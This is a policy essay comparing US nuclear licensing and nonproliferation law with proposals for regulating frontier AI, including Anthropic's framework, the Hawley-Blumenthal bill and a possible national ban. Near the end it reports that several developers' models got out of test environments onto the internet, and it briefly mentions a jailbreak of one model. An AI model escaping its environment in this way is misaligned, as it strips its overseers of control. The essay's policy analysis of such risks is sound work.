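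Amodei is not neutral, since he and his six co-founders own about a tenth of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the price of its first public shares. But he has also moved towards supporting stricter public control. According to Ya Libnan, he suggested in a 30 November essay that the government should have authority to block training as well as releases. Officials could then stop a dangerous project without gaining use of the model, which ownership would give them.

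To make a central project hard to abuse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal auditors, a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe separately from the people managing that risk, and prepared responses to emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. These are sensible precautions, but a response plan is of little use if the people who would carry it out answer to the person seizing power. Forethought argues more generally that the leaders of a single project could abandon its checks and balances by changing a policy, whereas a company cannot abolish its competitors.

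Section 91 has the same weakness. The President has to consent to weapons production every year, but he also commands the weapons, so the rule restrains the department and the military much more than him. An AI version would need yearly consent from somebody else, perhaps Congress, with the project losing its funds or chips if the consent expired.

Private development has dangers too. *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against concentrating AI in a single project, concedes that having many developers may make it harder to agree on high safety standards. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but warns against confidence either way.

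That verdict depends partly on a belief that governments can regulate the worst effects of competition between private companies, which looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now. By 2 December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, Congress had passed no new law requiring it to. If that continues, the realistic alternative to a government project is a private race with few rules, which is much worse than the alternative Forethought had in mind.

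## Licensing private reactors and licensing AI models

Section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act requires private reactors to be licensed, an alternative to both state ownership and a private race with few rules. The main proposals for regulating frontier models take a similar approach, although their supporters usually cite aviation.

### From application to operation

TerraPower, a company that Bill Gates co-founded, is building a 345-megawatt reactor cooled by liquid sodium in Kemmerer, Wyoming. After years of preliminary work with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it applied for a construction permit in March 2024, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. The NRC began its formal review that May. Its staff finished the environmental study in October 2025 and the safety evaluation in December. A committee of outside reactor experts normally reviews such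 applications too, but the NRC narrowed the committee's role in November 2026, The Vanguard USA reports.

Section 189 of the Act then requires a hearing, even if nobody objects to the plant. The Commission held a shortened hearing and authorised the permit on 4 March 2026, two years after TerraPower applied (NRC 2026). The plant was the first commercial reactor the NRC had approved for construction in nearly a decade. TerraPower started building in April (Nuclear News, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026).

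To run the reactor, TerraPower needs an operating licence as well as the permit, and the licence requires a second application and review. Under the NRC's regulations, the applicant must give "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger public health and safety, which is a lower standard than proof that no accident can happen. The Commission must also refuse a licence that it thinks would be "inimical to the common defense and security" (the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015)).

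At the construction stage, an applicant may leave some safety questions open if it has a plan to answer them before the plant is finished. Trade unions challenged this two-step system after the AEC approved a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie despite its experts' reservations. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would be on its side. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, though nobody was hurt. Douglas's objection applies more strongly to a developer that has spent billions of dollars training a model before anyone reviews it.

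An operating licence lasts up to forty years and can be renewed. The operator must report certain accidents immediately or risk losing its licence, and NRC inspectors check the plant for as long as it runs.

The NRC is now trying to speed up licensing. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to overhaul its rules within 18 months. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) dropped the environmental findings that the official in charge of the compulsory hearing used to make, because section 189 requires a hearing but no particular findings. Opponents of a plant can still demand a contested hearing. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), most applications for new reactors will follow an 18-month schedule with strict deadlines for contested hearings, in cases announced from 3 December 2026.

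### How the law separates civilian and military reactors

Civilian and military reactors rely on the same physics and can use the same materials, so the law separates them by who authorises them and where their products go. Section 101 exempts work under section 91, so the government has never needed an NRC licence for reactors that make plutonium for weapons. The Energy and War Departments can also authorise some reactors for research, demonstration and national security, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains.

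Since 1983 the Act has also forbidden anyone, including the government, to use special nuclear material from a licensed power reactor in a nuclear explosive. The rule does not cover tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, because tritium is not special nuclear material. The government obtains tritium from licensed power reactors in Tennessee.

Under an October 2026 rule, companies can also reuse safety data from Energy and War Department reactor projects when they apply for a commercial licence. Critics told the NRC that some of the data might be classified and that the risks accepted in those projects are different, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC answered that it would still review every application independently.

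Officials can enforce the 1983 rule because plutonium from a licensed reactor is a physical substance that they can track through records. A similar rule for AI would do very little to separate military from civilian use, since the army and a hospital can run copies of the same model at the same time. A regulator could set different conditions for different customers, but a licence for the model itself would have to cover the most dangerous thing anyone could do with it.

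### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June with Amodei's essay on AI policy, proposes rules for the largest developers. The rules would cover a company that develops models taking more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They concern four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of an AI system, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse.

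Covered developers would have to test their models for each risk and publish the results. They would publish a general risk report every six months. They would also publish a "system card" describing the tests and the model's abilities whenever they released a substantially more capable model or weakened a model's safeguards. They would report serious incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 15 days, and would have to protect their weights against outsiders and their own staff.

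Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the most capable models, question the staff and publish its own view of the risks. Anthropic admits that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random. An applicant for a reactor licence pays fees for the NRC's review but cannot choose the reviewers.

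The framework is more tentative than Amodei is in his essay about the government's power to block a release. It offers lawmakers a set of options in which an agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

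The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for each remedy and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The NRC has much more freedom, since it can refuse a licence when "in the opinion of the Commission" the reactor would be dangerous.

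These options are weaker than a licence. A reactor owner may not start the reactor without permission, whereas a developer under the framework could publish its system card and release the model the same day. If the evaluator concluded four months later that the model gives serious help with biological weapons, the agency could sue to restrict it. That would work if the developer had kept the weights on its own servers, but it would be useless if the developer had published them. Lawmakers who want something like section 101 would have to require a completed evaluation before release, at least for open weights.

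The June proposal also has no equivalent of the construction permit. Amodei has since suggested that the government should be able to block training too, which would add one.

OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block any release, and most of the institutions the plan depends on do not exist yet.

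Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds partly answer that charge, because a start-up below them would have no new duties. But Anthropic already publishes system cards and risk reports, so complying would take it less work than it would take a growing rival starting from nothing. The thresholds would also exempt a small company that cheaply produced a dangerous model, and Anthropic accepts that a capability test may have to replace the compute figure as training gets cheaper.

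### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times Anthropic's figure. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release a covered system, openly or commercially, without complying.

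The department would test the systems, in secret where necessary, and give each developer a report on the risks. The bill sets no standard that a system must meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if the tests went very badly. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the department would get no formal power to regulate, but calls the scheme "de facto" regulation because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines. It predicts that the scheme would become formal regulation.

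The minimum fine is $1 million a day, and a court could impose more. The minimum would ruin a small laboratory, but it would cost Anthropic about 0.5% of its revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day.

One of the programme's listed tasks mentions nationalisation. The department would draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It would send Congress its first plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and an update every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

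Two of the bill's provisions would cause trouble. The department could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, so the department could not lower the threshold on its own. The bill also defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which every chatbot sometimes does. That definition is harmless in a programme that collects data, but it is too broad for a regulator to use in deciding which models to refuse.

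The bill went to the Senate commerce committee on the day the senators introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no further action as of June 2026.

### What developers must do now

No federal statute requires a developer to have a frontier model tested or approved before release. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

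State law is stricter, but it mostly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. They do not need the state's permission to release a model. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass a transparency law in Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed and those close to existing industry practice became law.

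Senator Mark Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days in advance, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would create federal rules but suspend state AI laws for three years (FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026)). Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if it passes rules at least as strong as the framework's.

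The government can pressure a developer even without a licensing law. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model went offline after the government objected to a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. FGS Global reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The two sides then began discussing a common method for judging jailbreaks. A licensing law would have settled the method beforehand, set a deadline for a decision, and given Anthropic a right to appeal.

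### Why a reactor licence fits a model badly

The NRC licenses a particular reactor at a particular site. Engineers know the main ways it can fail, such as losing its coolant or its power supply, and can use decades of records on pumps and valves to estimate how likely each failure is. The operator needs the NRC's approval for any change that would significantly affect safety. Inspectors can visit the plant to check whether it matches the documents.

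A developer can't list everything its model might do, because customers keep finding new uses for it. The model also changes after it is tested. The developer may update it every few weeks, and customers connect it to other software, which can make it far more capable than it was when tested. If its weights are open, anyone can retrain it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly deals with these changes by covering anyone who "substantially modifies" a system, but it does not define "substantially". Requiring a new licence for every small change would overwhelm the regulator, while requiring one only for large changes would mean a developer could make a model dangerous in small steps.

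Amodei's comparison with aircraft works better in one respect, because a model, like an aircraft type, is one design with many identical copies. Mark and Scher describe how the Federal Aviation Administration approves the design of an aircraft type and then separately approves the manufacturer to produce copies. One careful review of a model could similarly cover all of its copies. Unlike aircraft, however, some models can be downloaded by the public or retrained by the companies that use them.

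Reactor licensing still offers a useful method. The applicant has to argue that its plant is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. An AI developer could likewise argue that its model is safe for a stated set of uses with stated safeguards, and it would lose its approval if it changed either without telling the regulator. This would work for models that customers reach through the developer's servers. For open weights, the developer would have to show that the model was safe without any safeguards, because users can remove them.

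### Why Congress would have to act

The NRC's power to license reactors is beyond dispute because Congress wrote it into section 101. No agency has similar authority over AI models in general. Mark and Scher explain why a president could not easily create that authority by reinterpreting an older statute.

Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must be explicit when it gives an agency far-reaching powers. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency used those words to push power companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that the phrase was too general to let the agency restructure the energy market. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings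 of unclear statutes.

AI licensing would clearly count as a major question. Mark and Scher cite private investment of more than $100 billion in 2024, and Anthropic alone raised more than that in its November 2026 share sales. Existing agencies and laws provide a weak basis for licensing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology sets voluntary standards and cannot punish anyone. The drug and aviation regulators can control AI in medical devices and aircraft, but not a general model before anyone has chosen a use for it. The Defense Production Act is meant for securing supplies rather than keeping a product off the market.

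Congress would have to say clearly that an agency may stop the release of a model, and roughly on what grounds, though the statute need not list every rule.

### Whether the rules could keep up

A new agency would then have to write detailed rules, and federal law makes that slow. Mark and Scher set out the usual steps for an important rule. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment. The agency answers the comments and revises the rule, and the budget office can take another 90 days over the final version:

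90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days

That is about eight months, not counting the time the agency spends writing the rule or answering comments. For a complicated rule, the comment period can last 180 days, which would bring the total to 360 days.

Epoch AI ranks models on an index that combines many tests of ability. Models that reached the top have stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change hands about five times during the 240 days.

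Another statute, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires an agency to get the budget office's approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but their total leaves out one of the steps they list, the budget office's 60-day review, which brings it to 268. An agency can do much of this while it writes the rule, so the approval process need not add the full 268 days. Regulating fewer than ten developers would not exempt the agency, because the budget office treats any reporting duty in a general rule as if it applied to at least ten.

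The comparison with seven weeks is somewhat misleading, because an agency does not need a new rule for every model. The NRC's older regulations assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water. Congress asked for more flexible ones in 2019, and the NRC finished them in March 2026, seven years later. In the meantime, its staff reviewed TerraPower's sodium-cooled design under the old rules. An AI agency could similarly apply a broad standard, such as reasonable assurance against catastrophe, to models that did not exist when it wrote the standard. It would still need to update its tests often, but it could publish them as guidance, which does not require public comment.

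The time needed to review each model may matter more. TerraPower waited two years for permission to build a plant that may run for forty years, but an AI model delayed that long would be obsolete. Even the 21 days in Warner's bill would take up three of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays on top. Developers would lose less than those three weeks suggest, because they could use the time for their own final tests and their American rivals would also have to wait.

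### Faster rules and weaker safeguards

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the AI agency from the budget office's reviews, from the paperwork law and, where necessary, from public comment. Without an exemption, the agency could try to skip public comment by showing "good cause", such as an emergency. Courts sometimes accept this. After the attacks of September 2001, aviation officials skipped public comment when they made rules for revoking the licences of pilots they considered a security risk, and an appeals court upheld the rules in 2004. But judges read the exception narrowly. In 2022 a district court struck down the federal mask rule for public transport, partly because health officials had not justified skipping public comment during a pandemic. A developer would bring the same challenge against an emergency AI rule, so a clear exemption from Congress would be much safer.

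The objection is that these delays protect people from bad rules, and recent nuclear rulemaking supports it. The proposal to reuse military reactor data drew nearly 140 comments, some from people worried about lower safety standards. FedScoop reports that the NRC responded by changing the text to confirm that the standards still applied. The NRC also dropped a plan to limit who could represent the public in contested hearings, according to the National Law Review. An AI agency that skipped public comment would miss corrections like these, and its first rules would probably contain more mistakes than the NRC's because it would have no experience. Developers would also have reason to fear favouritism, since Hegseth acted against Anthropic without the advance notice the law required.

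Congress could keep most of the protection by letting urgent rules take effect at once but expire after, say, six months unless the agency had taken comments and justified the rules by then. Similarly, Anthropic's framework would let the agency restrict a model immediately in an emergency, but the restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it in time.

Faster procedures would not help an agency with too few experts to use them. The NRC is speeding up its reviews while losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". An AI agency would start with no experienced staff and would have to compete for recruits with the companies it regulated.

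## What a national ban achieves when other countries can build

An American regulator has no authority over an AI company in Hangzhou or Paris. US nuclear law has the same limit. Section 92 covers some conduct abroad, but it has never stopped a foreign government from building a bomb. Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. As far as the public record shows, no company, terrorist group or individual has built one.

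Scarce material, cost, treaties, alliances and luck also contributed to that record, and most of them probably did more than criminal law, although anyone who proposes a ban on private AI would like to credit the nuclear ban.

### Why so few have the bomb

A group with money, scientists and no fear of prison, such as the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo, is the best test of the criminal law. In 1993 the sect bought a sheep station in Western Australia, apparently hoping to mine uranium, and its members also asked about buying nuclear weapons in Russia. Neither attempt succeeded. The sect turned to nerve gas, which its chemists could make, and in March 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway. It never got a bomb because it could not get a weapon or the material for one. A law against possession would hardly have deterred people willing to commit mass murder.

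Criminal law helps the police catch smugglers. Police in Georgia and Moldova have arrested several people trying to sell highly enriched uranium, in amounts far too small for a bomb. The police could step in that early because handling the material was already illegal.

The effect of section 92 inside the United States is harder to determine. No American company has had an obvious reason to build a bomb, since the government would be its only lawful customer, and until 1964 the government owned all the fissile material. If Congress had controlled the material but never passed the ban, there would probably still be no private bombs.

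Governments that wanted a bomb faced no criminal ban, and those that stopped did so for various reasons. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, describes several cases. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, including offers of protection and threats to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to withstand the pressure and got the bomb.

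The essay concludes that people who offer the nuclear regime as a model for AI describe the regime too favourably. That is mostly right, though the essay oversimplifies some of the history. It credits Israeli air strikes with destroying Iraq's programme, but after the 1981 strike Iraq began a larger, secret one, which ended only with the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed. Inspectors also made American pressure more effective. Their findings in Taiwan in the 1970s gave Washington grounds to demand that the weapons work there stop.

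Supporters of the nonproliferation regime often quote President Kennedy, who predicted in 1963 that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade. Ten years later there were probably six. His mistake is weak evidence that the treaties worked, because he may have been too pessimistic.

Deterrence and luck help explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. According to the essay, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American fighters with nuclear weapons also took off to protect a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. A ban on private weapons could not have made either incident safer, because the weapons belonged to governments.

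### Britain after 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 immediately cut Britain off from American information on atomic energy. British scientists had helped to start the Manhattan Project, and about two dozen of them worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed that the two countries would continue to cooperate fully after the war, but most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when they passed the Act. The Act barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place, and its secrecy rules also closed off military information.

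In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Britain tested its first weapon off the Australian coast in October 1952, less than six years after the decision. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the following year Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States and Britain could share weapons information again.

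The cut-off probably made the British bomb slower and more expensive to build, but it also gave ministers a reason to want it, because they could no longer rely on American help. Twelve years later, Britain had its own weapons and the United States had reversed the policy.

Britain was unusually well placed to catch up because some of its scientists had already worked on a bomb. Foreign AI developers have similar advantages. They employ people who studied or worked in the United States, they can read most of the field's basic research, and they can train their own models on answers from American models. They would keep what they had already learned even if an American law ended all this tomorrow.

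### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was still debating the Act, the United States offered to give up its bombs. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. He insisted that no country could veto the punishment of violators, and that the United States would destroy its weapons only once the controls were working.

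The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and then discuss controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but no plan could work without Soviet consent.

Either order would have required one government to trust the other for years. Stalin already had his own bomb project, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any version of the plan. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

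Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that experts and officials who think about superintelligence often look to the short American nuclear monopoly for lessons. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and got no agreement, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the leading country can bargain from strength.

### How the private ban became nearly universal

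By the 1960s both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. That shared interest led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined, though France and China joined only in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

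IAEA inspectors check governments' accounts of their nuclear material, using methods much like the inventory balances American licensees keep. For years they checked mainly what a government had declared, so Iraq could hide a weapons programme in the 1980s. Since 1997 the agency has asked countries to accept a further agreement that lets inspectors look beyond those declarations.

The treaty is a promise between governments, so a country could keep it and still have no law against its citizens selling enrichment equipment. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan exploited that gap. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and led its enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They used middlemen in several European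 countries, a trading hub in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia, which then had no general law controlling the export of such equipment.

In October 2003 the authorities in an Italian port found centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory on a ship bound for Libya. Two months later Libya renounced its weapons programme. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

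The UN Security Council responded that April by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid any "non-State actor" to manufacture, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure the related materials and control their export. The Council used its power to deal with threats to peace, so the resolution binds all UN members, including those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

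The resolution's list of forbidden acts and its exception are both similar to those in section 92. It defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so it does not cover a weapons contractor working for its government. Enforcement is much weaker, because the committee that reviews governments' reports has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. Many countries still lack some of the laws the resolution requires.

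Governments accepted Resolution 1540 quickly because it restricted non-state actors, and outlawing private bombs did not require governments to give up any industry or weapons of their own. An AI version would be harder to agree on because the non-state actors include some of the most valuable companies in the world, which governments want to succeed. Under a narrower rule requiring every state to outlaw the use of AI to build biological weapons, governments would give up as little as they did under Resolution 1540.

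A permissive country would also be more useful to an AI developer than Malaysia was to Khan, because the developer can send model weights over the internet. Khan had to ship his customers crates of machinery, which officials could find.

### What a US ban would do alone

If Congress banned private companies from training new frontier models and no other country followed, the ban would immediately stop most of the leading developers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 percent. The immediate effect would be far larger than that of the 1946 nuclear ban, because no private bomb project existed then.

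How long a national ban would hold back the worldwide frontier depends on how far behind other countries are. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In October 2025, it had estimated that the best open-weight models from any country were about three months behind the best models overall. The open-weight lag was shorter partly because American companies, especially Meta, had released some of the leading open models.

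These averages come from a broad index of test results. A model can match an older rival on this index and still be worse at long, difficult tasks, so the practical gap may be wider. The averages also describe the past, and a large American advance can widen the gap for a while.

If foreign developers are *L* months behind when the ban begins, and then progress at *s* times their previous speed, they reach the abandoned American frontier after

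months bought = *L* / *s*

| Lag when the ban begins | Same speed as before | Three-quarters speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 7 months | 7 | 9.3 | 14 |
| 14 months | 14 | 18.7 | 28 |

Foreign progress might slow because there would be no new American models to learn from, or it might speed up if foreign companies hired the researchers who had lost their jobs and bought the chips that American companies no longer needed. Export controls could limit the sale of chips, but the government would struggle to stop the researchers from leaving. If Congress copied section 92's reach over Americans abroad, Google could not move the work to its London laboratory, but a British company that hired the laboratory's British staff could continue it.

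China would benefit most from a US ban. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all published the weights of capable models. Europe's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, also publishes many of its models' weights, but it has far less computing power than the leading American companies, and its models have generally trailed the best Chinese ones.

American users could download the foreign models too. Gibbons quotes the *Foreign Affairs* essay's remark that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. If a ban covered only training, Americans could still run Chinese models, which would soon be better than anything American companies could lawfully make. Even if the ban covered possession, the models would still be available in other countries.

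### Would a ban hand the lead to rivals?

President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, a US ban would give the most important technology of the century to a rival that keeps building. Kluth writes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, that neither the US nor China wants to slow down, because Washington thinks it is slightly ahead and sees no need to, while Beijing cannot ease off without falling further behind.

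This objection applies fully only to a ban that also covers the government. Section 92 exempts the government's own nuclear programme, and the United States built more than 30,000 warheads by the 1960s without allowing any private ones. If Congress copied the whole arrangement for AI, a government project could continue while private companies stopped. The country might keep its technical lead, but it would lose a huge civilian industry and concentrate a dangerous amount of power in the state.

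Kluth uses two models from game theory to describe the race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players would be better off if both stopped, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. If one will not swerve, the other does better to swerve, because losing is better than crashing. Kluth thinks AI is now closer to Chicken, with extinction as the crash, because companies are building systems that can act in ways nobody intended.

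If he is right, stopping alone could be rational even if China continued. But unlike a driver who swerves, a country that stops may not be safe. If the danger is that one developer loses control of its AI, a Chinese developer could cause the catastrophe even after every American company had closed. People who support a ban for this reason need other countries to stop too, so a national ban is useful to them mainly if it gives governments time to reach an agreement.

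### Using the lead to bargain

The best historical case for stopping first is the American biological weapons programme, which President Nixon ended in November 1969 without waiting for other countries. His decision helped to produce a 1972 treaty banning such weapons, which the Soviet Union joined. But the treaty did not restrain the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. The Soviet government secretly expanded its own programme, which the treaty's lack of inspections made easier.

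An AI agreement would therefore need a way to check compliance. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws lessons from the long effort to verify nuclear agreements. He warns against planning only for the worst case and stresses how much depends on definitions. He also wants technical experts to start work even while an agreement looks politically unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. The history of nuclear testing supports him. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 to study how to detect secret tests. Five years later their governments banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where monitoring was easiest, but not underground, because they could not agree on inspections.

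The leading country could also offer something in return. The *Foreign Affairs* essay describes Belfield's proposal for an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only countries with adequate domestic rules could have powerful chips. Under the nuclear treaty, countries similarly get access to civilian technology in exchange for restraint. The offer could persuade countries that depend on American chips, but China is building its own and would have much less reason to agree.

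Some writers expect governments to use force instead. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues that great powers will attack a rival's AI data centres, with cyberattacks or even bombs, before they let it build superintelligence alone. If that is right, a country that stopped its own work could still threaten to stop others. But force has a mixed record even against weaker states. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far. An attack on China's data centres would be far more dangerous because China has nuclear weapons.

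The United States and China have made a little progress by agreement, though not on limiting what companies may train. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But AI can also influence a launch decision through the information leaders receive. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* recommends that governments also examine sensors, intelligence systems and other supporting technology. In September 2026, after Trump met Xi, Washington announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, Axios reported.

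Perry World House sees more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on most other issues in either field. Such agreements would not restrict commercial frontier models. Perry World House also thinks governments are unlikely to rebuild the old system of arms treaties now that there are three major nuclear powers instead of two. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, and this year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document.

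### AI without a Hiroshima

The *Foreign Affairs* essay gives another reason to expect slow progress. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned fear of nuclear weapons into political action, and AI has had no comparable event. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet, which alarmed officials in Washington. But these incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not done large-scale damage, so the essay argues that they are unlikely to sustain the political pressure needed for lasting oversight. It adds that waiting for a disaster would be too dangerous.

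A disaster might not produce cooperation. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb. A disaster caused by AI could likewise convince some governments that they need the technology before their rivals have more of it.

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty took another 22 years. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks. The nuclear record supports that order, but a 22-year wait for a treaty would far outlast any lead the United States has in AI.
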